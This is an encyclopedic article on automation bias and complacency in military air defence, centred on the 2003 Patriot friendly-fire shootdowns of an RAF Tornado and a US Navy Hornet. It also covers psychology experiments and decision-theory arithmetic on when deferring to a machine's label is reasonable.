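# Military deaths linked to operators deferring to automated systems

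## Terms, and what counts as a case

Armed forces use automated systems to detect threats, label them, and recommend or carry out a response. In many of these systems a person has the authority to refuse, which helps only if that person notices when the system is wrong. People have died when the person did not notice or did not look. On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot ground-based air-defence missile system shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait from Iraq, killing both crew. The system had labelled the aircraft an incoming missile and its operators had acted on the label, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of an RAF board of inquiry.

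### Complacency, bias and the errors they produce

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system too little because one assumes it is working correctly. *Automation bias* means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants, even when other information contradicts it. Although complacency is a fault of attention and bias a fault of judgement, the two overlap in practice. An operator who has stopped looking at the underlying radar data has no contrary information to weigh, and will fire on a false label as readily as a colleague who saw the data and discounted them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses "automation bias" for both reduced vigilance and the severe form, in which users prefer the system's recommendation to evidence that contradicts it.

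The distinction between complacency and bias is still worth keeping because they require different evidence. An investigator can show complacency from a log of which screens an operator opened, but to show bias, the investigator must establish that the operator received contrary information and disregarded it.

Both lapses lead to two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is a failure to act because the machine raised no alert. A *commission error* is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when a crew launches at a friendly aircraft that the computer has mislabelled. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgement. This can also be deadly, as when an air-defence crew disbelieves a correct missile warning.

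How much an operator should trust a label depends partly on the *base rate*, which is how common a thing is before considering evidence about the particular case. In an invented example, a battery tracks 1,000 objects, one of which is a hostile missile. Its computer recognises 99 per cent of missiles but also mislabels 1 per cent of everything else as a missile. The screen will show about eleven missile symbols, ten of them false. An operator who knows only that the computer is "99 per cent accurate" will trust each symbol far too much.

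### From detection to launch

An air-defence engagement starts when a radar pulse bounces off an object. The return gives a plot, which is the object's position at one moment. The system calculates altitude, speed and direction from a series of plots. It now has a *track*, which is an object it is following and which operators see as a symbol with data attached.

The computer then compares the track with stored criteria and gives it a *classification*, a label such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile. An *anti-radiation missile* homes in on radar emissions. A crew that sees this label has reason to think its own radar is the target, which makes the rules on self-defence relevant and leaves less time to question the label.

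*Identification friend or foe*, or IFF, is a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with a valid code. The Ministry of Defence summary lists five modes, including an unencrypted code (Mode 1) and an encrypted one (Mode 4). A valid reply is good evidence of a friend. Silence is much harder to interpret, because it can come from an enemy, from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, or from any aircraft if the battery querying it lacks the right codes. American manuals have differed on how to treat a missing reply. *FM 44-46*, a US Army manual, classes a target that gives a wrong reply or none as unknown. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warns that the IFF equipment itself may be faulty and advises getting as many air units as possible to look at the contact, but it tells crews who are short of time to assume the contact is an enemy.

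The Ministry of Defence reports that Patriot identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. An operator who sees a missile symbol and takes the lack of a reply as confirmation has therefore counted the same fact twice.

The *rules of engagement* are orders stating when a unit may fire. They apply alongside criteria for self-defence and orders that reserve parts of the airspace for friendly traffic. If the label, the IFF result and the rules all support firing, the only remaining step is the launch.

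### What a person can still do in each mode

Patriot crews set the level of automation separately for identification and engagement, so a battery can let the computer assign identities while leaving the launch decision to a person. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's ship-borne counterpart, and find much the same range of automation levels in both.

| Mode | What the system does | What the person does | What the person can still prevent |
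|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Detects and tracks objects | Judges each track from its location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions, assigns an identity, and orders any launch | A wrong identity as well as a wrong launch |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Identifies threats and ranks them | Orders the launch | A wrong launch, by withholding the order |
| Automatic engagement | Fires at whatever meets its criteria | Supervises | A wrong launch, by halting the engagement in time |

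The important difference between the last two rows is what happens when the operator does nothing. Under *semi-automatic engagement*, the system doesn't fire until a person acts, so an operator who hesitates or looks away delays the launch. Under *automatic engagement*, the same operator allows the launch to go ahead. Semi-automatic operation is therefore a strong safeguard in principle, but only if the operator makes a fresh judgement before giving the order. Kahn and colleagues cite one researcher's view that a semi-automatic system operated by poorly trained staff is in effect fully automatic.

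Automation can also limit what an operator can question. Aegis has a setting that removes tracks from the display if they match the criteria for false returns, such as weather clutter. This greatly reduces distraction for the crew, but operators cannot query a track that has been removed from the screen.

Some of the relevant systems do not control weapons. A *decision-support system* is software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions while a person formally decides. Its closest equivalent to semi-automatic engagement is a person signing a list that the software has drawn up. As with a launch order, it can be unclear whether that person made an independent judgment or deferred to the software. The time available often differs greatly. The Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute, whereas a planner with a list of fixed targets may have days.

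### The tests

A death counts as linked to an operator's deference when four things are true:

1. The machine's output was wrong, stale or misunderstood.
2. A person had the authority to refuse the output or to check it.
3. That person accepted it or did not check it.
4. Deaths followed.

"Wrong" covers a false label. "Stale" covers information that was true when someone entered it but no longer is. "Misunderstood" covers equipment that was not in the state its operator believed it was in. The authority in the second test includes the power to halt an automatic engagement, so an incident can still count if the system fired by itself.

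All four tests deliberately concern only conduct and events, because what the operator was thinking is usually the least documented part of the record. An incident can therefore pass every test without anyone having been biased. For example, a crew with a minute to decide, a missile symbol on the screen and no other source of information may have made the best decision available.

Applying the tests therefore also means asking whether the operator could have obtained contrary information in the time available. If the operator could have, but did not use it, complacency or bias becomes a plausible explanation. If the information was out of reach, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the system, wrote its criteria or left the crew without a second source. The answer is often a matter of degree. For example, a crew with one minute to decide may be able to telephone headquarters, but the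 call may take three minutes.

### Two incidents that fail

The deadliest Patriot failure of the 1991 Gulf War does not count as a case, because it was attributed to a calculation error rather than to operators deferring to the system. On 25 February an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, traced the failure to the way the system's computer handled time. After a Patriot radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and processes returns only from that region of sky, known as the range gate. The prediction depends on the time, which the system's clock counted in whole tenths of a second. The computer converted this count into a real number using 24-bit registers, which introduced a small error that grew the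 longer the system ran. After eight hours the clock was off by 0.0275 seconds and the range gate by about 55 metres; after 100 hours they were off by 0.34 seconds and 687 metres. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar looked in the wrong place and the crew never engaged the Scud.

Dhahran passes the first and last tests, because the output was wrong and people died, but it was a malfunction rather than a case. The crew had no recommendation to refuse and no sign on the screen that a check was due, so it would be a stretch to call their inaction an omission error. They could only restart the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, and they had little reason to. The people who knew most about the drift were at the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama. They had learned of it from Israeli data on 11 February, and on 21 February the office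 warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. The office did not say how long was too long, and Army officials had not used the Israeli data to work out the answer, which was about 20 hours. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the strike. Dhahran would be much closer to a case if the warning had included the number and the crew had ignored it.

*Machine Failing*, a scholarly article on software in military accidents, also calls Dhahran a malfunction and attributes it to the distance between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the code. The article distinguishes a narrow sense of software failure, in which code does not meet its performance requirements, from a broad one, in which software that performs as specified still contributes to an accident. Even Dhahran does not fit neatly in the narrow sense, because Patriot's designers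 expected it to run for only a few hours in one place. Deference belongs mostly to the broad sense, because the code may do what its programmers intended while the person relying on it expects something else.

The second excluded case at first looked like a repeat of 2003. On the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, and early rumours blamed a Patriot. Within days, the defence news site TWZ relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on three people familiar with the initial accounts, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible. *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) described video, probably genuine but unconfirmed,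 of an engagement so close that both types of aircraft appear in the same frame. A former F/A-18 pilot whom Newdick consulted could suggest only a procedural mistake in which a ground controller directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and thought even that "bordering on implausible".

The incident does not count as a case because all six aircrew ejected safely. Even if they had died, it would be a weak candidate, because nobody has shown that a machine gave the pilot a wrong output, let alone that the pilot relied on one. An American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 does not count either, because the pilot survived. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reported that Central Command's preliminary assessment was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

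### Grades of evidence

The Kuwait shootdown shows why the source of a claim matters. The strongest grade of source is a *published official inquiry*. The RAF board had the Tornado's accident data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. GAO's investigators had the further advantage of coming from outside the Army. They examined the Patriot's program code and repeated the key calculations themselves. Such inquiries are most reliable on physical sequence and timing, and less so on blame, particularly when an armed service is examining itself or an ally. The public may also get only a summary, as it did with the Tornado.

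A *leaked or unreleased inquiry* may rest on equally good material, but outsiders cannot see what it left out or how firmly it stated its conclusions. Sometimes no findings are public. Central Command said in March 2026 that the cause of the F-15E losses was under investigation. Seven months later, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed them only as friendly fire, with no finding on the cause.

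*Anonymous testimony* can reveal what no institution would publish, and in Kuwait it corrected the early rumour within a day or so. But readers cannot judge how much the speaker saw or stands to gain. Several anonymous sources are better than one, provided they did not all hear the story from the same person.

*Scholarly reconstruction* relies on the other kinds of evidence. It can connect a crew's decision to training or procurement years earlier, which an accident board may have no remit to do. But its factual claims can be no more certain than the records it uses, and authors tend to select incidents that suit a theory. Psychological terms usually first appear at this stage. The RAF summary lists eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and "automation bias" is not among them. Later researchers made that diagnosis, and Kahn and colleagues quote and follow them.

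## Why people stop checking a machine that is usually right

Researchers who diagnose automation bias in military accidents draw on psychology, mostly on experiments in simulated civil flying. Unlike an accident board, the experimenters knew exactly when the machine was wrong and could give the same job to people who had no machine. But nobody's life depended on the outcome, and people may check less carefully when a mistake has no consequences.

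### How checking declines

The standard account comes from a review by two psychologists, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, called *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Other researchers had mostly treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems. Parasuraman and Manzey traced both to the way people divide their attention. Applied to an air-defence operator, their account runs roughly as follows:

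1. The system labels tracks correctly for a long time, and the operator comes to expect correct labels.
2. Other work competes for attention, such as radio calls, status reports or a second screen. The operator has to neglect something, and neglects the task that seems to be looking after itself.
3. The operator looks at the underlying data less often, or still opens the window showing a track's speed and altitude but takes in little of it.
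4. The system makes a mistake and the operator misses it, which leads to an omission or a commission error.
5. Far more often, the system makes no mistake. The operator has skipped a check, saved some time and come to no harm, so skipping the next one feels safer.

An operator can look at a screen without taking anything in. This complicates investigations, because a log showing that the operator opened the screen is only weak evidence that they really checked the information on it.

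Experience also makes checking seem unnecessary, because failures are rare and many go unnoticed. Suppose a system is wrong 1 per cent of the time. An operator who carefully checks 100 outputs has a 37 per cent chance of finding no mistakes, and could reasonably wonder whether the effort was worthwhile. An operator who doesn't check learns even less, because a missed mistake that does no visible damage looks like a success. Noticing a failure, however, encourages closer checking. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not remove it.

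### The founding experiments

Competing tasks are central to this account largely because of a study published 17 years earlier, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). In it, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

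After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability alternated. When monitoring was their only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. The constant routines included poor ones, so consistency seems to have dulled attention even when the routine was not especially good. The lapse developed within minutes, so it does not require a long career with trusted equipment.

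That comparison was between two kinds of automation, so it left open whether people with no automated help would have missed the same events. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students complete eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

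Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported that students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3 per cent of the same events. It also reported that students with the aid followed about 65 per cent of its wrong directives, although their instruments contradicted it. Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, *Automation*, added that only one student resisted all six wrong directives and that nearly a quarter followed every one.

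Her figures also show what the students gained from the aid. The table gives average numbers of correct responses, some calculated by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong directive | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, users gave about 11 more correct responses on routine events and about six fewer when it was silent or wrong. Anyone who tested only overall performance would have approved it. In air defence, however, one wrong launch can do more harm than many correct labels do good, so a system could improve average performance and still make the outcome worse.

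The aid alerted its users to 94 per cent of events, though not always with the right directive, but on average they estimated the figure at about 81 per cent. They relied on the aid despite underestimating it, so blind faith does not explain these results. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today listed several explanations that Skitka and her colleagues had offered, including a preference for the least mental effort, a tendency to slack off when someone else shares the work, and obedience to the computer as an authority. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

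Pilots, who are a better guide to trained crews than students earning course credit, behaved similarly in a related experiment that Aviation Today described. They flew simulated trips with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, and later presented a false fire message. Nearly all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Investigators should therefore be careful with a crew's account of how it normally treats warnings, because even a sincere account may not match what the crew does.

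### The effect with current AI

These experiments used automated aids from the 1990s. Later studies, mostly in medicine and programming, have found similar behaviour with newer technology or with advice that people believed came from it.

A radiology experiment comes closest to the sequence that Parasuraman and Manzey described. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions from what was supposedly a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of images that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The researchers had simulated the AI, so the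 experiment measured how doctors treat advice they believe comes from a machine.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. In the trial, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with access to recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for those who received sound advice throughout. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent for the other group.

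Assuming the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the doctors facing planted errors still chose the correct leading diagnosis in about 62 per cent of the affected cases. The trial therefore does not show that most doctors gave in to bad advice. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may have arisen because doctors lacked good advice, rather than because they followed bad advice. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters little because the researchers supplied the mistakes themselves.

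Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people supervising a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs largely on its own. The 36 participants received correct code, code that visibly failed, or code that passed the available checks despite a hidden defect. They readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one described the habit much as the attention model would predict: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another had become more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

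Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that automation bias persists with new AI tools. However, *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) found that algorithm aversion was the more common error among both West Point cadets and the general public.

### When deferring is reasonable

Military operators often have much less time than doctors or programmers. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), the engineer M. L. Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, argued that people tend to disregard contrary information, or not look for it, once they have accepted a computer's solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. She thought high levels of automation suit rigid tasks on which the system rarely fails. She favoured keeping people actively involved in command and control decisions, because circumstances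 keep changing and no aid is perfectly reliable.

Time pressure can also make deference more reasonable, because a person with no chance to check must either act on the system's label or ignore it. The right choice depends on how likely the label is to be correct and how much harm each mistake would do.

In the same invented example, a classifier flags 99 per cent of real missiles and 1 per cent of friendly aircraft, and every track is one or the other. A missile is therefore 99 times as likely to be flagged, so a flag multiplies the odds that a track is a missile by 99. If 1 track in 500 is a missile, the odds rise from 1 to 499 before the flag to 99 to 499 after it, a probability of about 17 per cent. If only 1 track in 10,000 is a missile, the same equipment shows the same symbol, but the odds rise from 1 to 9,999 before the flag to 99 to 9,999 after it, a probability of about 1 per cent.

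Almost all tracks are friendly aircraft that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged, so a crew could have excellent reasons to trust its routine labels but hardly any to trust its missile warnings. What the crew learns from experience depends on whether it finds out about the false flags. If it does, it may start ignoring all flags, including correct ones.

The cost of each mistake determines how probable a missile must be to justify firing. Let p be the probability that the track is a missile, L_f the loss from shooting a friend, and L_m the loss from letting a missile through. For simplicity, assume that correct decisions cost nothing, that interceptors always hit, and that a missile always gets through if the crew holds fire. Firing does harm only if the track is a friend, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_f. Holding fire does harm only if the track is a missile, so its expected loss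 is p × L_m. Firing is the better choice when

(1 − p) × L_f < p × L_m

which rearranges to

p > L_f / (L_f + L_m)

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent and the flag alone does not justify firing at either base rate. If the missile would do nine times as much harm, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. This would be the case if the missile would kill 18 people in a barracks and the friendly aircraft had a crew of two. With 1 missile in 500 tracks, the probability of 17 per cent is above the threshold, so an operator who knows nothing else does better to fire. With 1 in 10,000, the probability is only about 1 per cent, and firing on the flag would be reckless. The break-even point is about 1 missile in 900 tracks.

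Even at the higher base rate, about five in six launches would be at friendly aircraft. That is a terrible result for a policy that counts as reasonable, and it arises because the crew is allowed only two choices. A crew with some time left can check before deciding. Suppose the check always reveals the truth, but the delay carries a chance c of letting a real missile through. Checking then has an expected loss of p × c × L_m. With 1 missile in 500 tracks and the same losses as before, checking is better than firing at once unless c is above about 56 per cent. Firing at once may therefore be a serious mistake when the crew has a little time to check, even if it would be right with no time.

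The pilots who shut down an engine may have similarly weighed the harm each mistake could do. An unnecessary shutdown usually does much less harm than ignoring a real fire, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. An air-defence crew faces a harder problem because its screen doesn't show the base rate. Its headquarters is more likely to know how many friendly flights are due and how many missiles the enemy has been launching, and can help the crew by passing this on.

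### What an unused check is worth

A person who reviews a machine's output is supposed to catch its mistakes. In another invented example, a machine gets 1 per cent of its outputs wrong, and an independent checker who examines every output misses 10 per cent of the errors. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are wrong and the checker misses 10 of them. The combined error rate is 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the machine's own rate.

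Now suppose that the checker has grown used to the machine and accepts 80 per cent of its outputs unexamined. If the errors fall evenly across the outputs, 80 of the 100 get through without a look. The checker examines the other 20 and misses two of them. The combined error rate is now 0.82 per cent:

0.01 × (0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.0082

The checker used to remove 90 per cent of the machine's errors and now removes 18 per cent. The paperwork doesn't show this drop, because a person still approves every output.

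A checker who focuses on the most doubtful outputs will do better than this. But the silent defects in the coding experiment suggest that this strategy is limited, because the most dangerous errors may not look doubtful.

Checking every output still adds little safety if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the machine. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, argues that safety depends on how likely the person and the machine are to fail together. If their errors are only weakly correlated, even a fairly inaccurate machine can make the pair much safer. If the checker relies on the same faulty data as the machine, most of that benefit disappears. A diligent checker who misses 90 per cent of the machine's errors for this reason leaves a combined error rate of 0.9 per cent, which is worse than that of the checker who skips four outputs in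 five. Adding people may not help if they all watch the same display. In a follow-up experiment by Skitka, a second crew member reduced neither omission nor commission errors.

### Whether complacency is a fault

Calling an operator complacent implies that the operator should have checked the machine more often. The engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this in 2000, writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*).

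The objection to calling operators complacent is reasonable because nobody can watch everything at once. A person with several displays has to divide their attention among them, and it often makes sense to look least at the one that seldom fails. Even someone who does this perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the reliable display fails. An investigator who starts from the accident sees that missed signal but not the many times the same habit freed the operator to catch something else, and so may call an operator complacent who was only unlucky.

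People seem to weigh whether checking is worth the effort. The AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed checked important work more closely and let trivial work through. In the last invented example, where the machine errs 1 per cent of the time and the checker catches 90 per cent of errors, a check is worth making only if an undetected error would be more than about 111 times as bad as having to do the check. Much office work falls below that threshold, but a decision to kill someone hardly ever does, unless checking itself puts lives at risk by causing a delay or drawing attention away from another threat. The argument that it was rational to check only some of the machine's outputs is therefore a better defence for a crew under attack than for staff with days to review a list.

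The evidence on whether people monitor automation efficiently is mixed. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compared participants' monitoring in earlier experiments with a calculated optimum, which was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which counts against calling their behaviour rational. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less so.

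Alberdi et al. (2009) raised a more practical concern about the related term "over-reliance", arguing that it can reflect a misunderstanding of what causes these errors. Organisations then favour retraining operators or changing procedures, which does not deal with all of the causes.

Defenders of the concept can accept much of this. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed complacency to the interaction of the machine, the situation and the person, so bad design can contribute to it. To answer the charge of hindsight, defenders need a measure of checking that does not depend on whether an accident followed. An experimenter can decide in advance which data a person must consult to verify an output, then record whether the person consults them. An operator who skips those data is complacent in this descriptive sense even when the machine is right.

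Skitka's comparison group also weakens the claim that complacency exists only in hindsight. The students without the aid had the same instruments and joystick tracking task, yet they missed only 3 per cent of the events that the aid failed to announce to the other group. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent, which workload alone cannot explain. If they had sensibly shifted attention from the gauges to tracking, their tracking might have improved, but it was not significantly better than the comparison group's. They could have responded to the aid's announcements and still glanced at the gauges.

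None of this proves that an individual operator deserves blame. An investigator would have to show that someone with the same workload, time and knowledge of the base rate would have had good reason to check the machine's output and been able to do so. If most of the operator's colleagues usually skipped the same check, the design of the job is a more likely cause than one person's carelessness.

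## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army sent Patriot batteries to the 2003 invasion of Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, but they had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Crews therefore had almost no reason to fire on a track displayed as an aircraft, even an unidentified one, but different rules applied if the system displayed the same track as a missile. Twice in less than two weeks, Patriot operators fired on a friendly aircraft that their system had labelled a missile, killing three airmen in total.

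### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, with Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams on board. It was 2.48 a.m. on 23 March in Kuwait but still 22 March in GMT, so sources give different dates for the loss. The pilot had just begun his descent.

A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its system began tracking the Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the symbol on the screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no answer. With about one minute to decide, they fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 metres) and killed both men aboard instantly. FlightGlobal (2004) adds that the operators were newly trained, had up to 50 tracks to monitor and engaged the aircraft at a range of 25 kilometres.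 Their unit had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

The computer applied its criteria as written. Those criteria allowed a very broad range of flight profiles, to cover the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the Tornado's profile fell within that range once it began its descent. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Iraq ultimately fired no anti-radiation weapons, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of accidents involving automated systems, but a crew on the third night of the air campaign could not have known that.

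An encrypted Mode 4 reply would have prevented the label and the launch. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, so the board looked for a fault in the aircraft. Groundcrew had tested the Tornado's IFF before engine start, and an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had not reported a problem. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments might not have shown.

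These findings contradicted early rumours that blamed the dead men. Riggs (2004), a Texas television journalist who had travelled with a Patriot battalion, noted in *Blue On Blue* published claims that they had failed to turn on their IFF. The board found that the navigator had checked the switches at the appropriate times and had not turned the system off, deliberately or by accident. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) relayed a report that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft. The board found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures. The board added that it might have taken a different route if the people who wrote those procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles could reach.

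All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. However, if a power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 even if the battery had loaded the codes. The public summary does not establish whether this happened.

The battery probably lacked the codes partly because it was isolated. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, referring to the battery's isolation and not to how much the computer did by itself. Government Executive quoted an Army briefing that warned against "autonomous fire units" and took it as advice to operate Patriot manually, but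 the Army may have meant that batteries should stay connected. The board thought that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them:

- the criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile
- the rules of engagement for such missiles
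- Patriot firing doctrine and crew training
- the battery's autonomous operation
- the battery's IFF procedures
- the fault in the Tornado's IFF
- aircraft routing and airspace control
- orders and instructions, in particular misleading guidance to aircrew about flying without IFF

Five of the eight contributing factors concern Patriot and the people who ran it, but the recommendations dealt mainly with what the British could change themselves. The head of RAF Strike Command wanted every aircraft to complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and the Tornado to be modified so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning.

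### Deference and obedience

US Central Command announced its own conclusions on 14 May 2004. The American Forces Press Service reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) that investigators found the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. They found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. Central Command officials said the Patriot system had misidentified the aircraft because its transponder had failed.

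The British and American investigators agreed that the crew had followed the rules but disagreed about whether the rules were adequate. The RAF board concluded that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from shooting down a friendly aircraft in self-defence. Central Command's explanation is incomplete. A dead transponder explains why the Tornado did not respond to identification signals, but a descending bomber matched a missile's profile only because the criteria were so broad.

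The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence but left the choice to the crew, who could follow the rules and still defer to the machine. Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the board's words, so a well-drilled crew would defer to the system when making that choice. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft "in following its self-defence rules of engagement".

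The board found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore have been a way to check the classification without extra equipment. But the board did not say publicly how long the crew would have had to wait, or whether the minute available would have been enough. The crew had no way to know that the symbol was about to change, their training had not focused on identifying false alarms, and waiting could have killed them if the symbol was right.

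The incident meets all four criteria for a case: the label was false, the crew could have held fire, they accepted the label, and two men died. It is much harder to show that the crew was biased or complacent, because the published findings contain no evidence that they had contrary information to disregard. Neither government has said whether anyone checked the track's speed and altitude or tried to query headquarters through the relay.

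### How radars can create a missile

The US Navy F/A-18C Hornet that a Patriot battery shot down on 2 April was probably mislabelled for a different reason. A radar measures distance by timing an echo, multiplying the time by the speed of light, and halving the result because the pulse travels out and back. This works only if the echo comes from the radar's own pulse.

The MIT physicist Theodore Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, argued that two Patriot radars operating near each other in the same mode could break this assumption:

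1. Both radars send pulses at the same aircraft.
2. A pulse from radar B bounces off the aircraft and reaches radar A slightly later than A's own echo.
3. Radar A treats the late arrival as another echo of its own pulse, and so plots a second object farther away in the same direction.
4. The false object moves as the aircraft moves. At certain altitudes and distances between the radars, its height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a ballistic missile.

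The extra distance at which the false object appears is

½ × (c × Δt + ΔR)

where c is the speed of light, Δt is how much later radar B sent its pulse, and ΔR is how much farther that pulse had to travel to reach the aircraft. Postol's example has the second pulse arriving 0.1 milliseconds late. Light covers 30 kilometres in that time, so the false object appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft.

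The false object also appears higher than the aircraft. If an aircraft is 30 kilometres from the radar at an altitude of 9 kilometres, a false object 15 kilometres farther along the same line would appear at 13.5 kilometres, ignoring the curve of the Earth. If the aircraft then flies away at a constant height until it is 40 kilometres from the radar, and the delay stays the same, the false object drops to about 12.4 kilometres. An aircraft in level flight can therefore produce a track that appears to descend.

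Postol called this a guess, and he had to estimate where the batteries were. But others have also blamed interference. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the history compiled by the Army command responsible for Patriot said that electronic signals interfered with one another on the crowded battlefield, and that this could have contributed to the loss of the American fighter. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who examined both shootdowns for the Army, attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. *Machine Failing* accepts Postol's explanation for the Hornet but considers it irrelevant to the Tornado.

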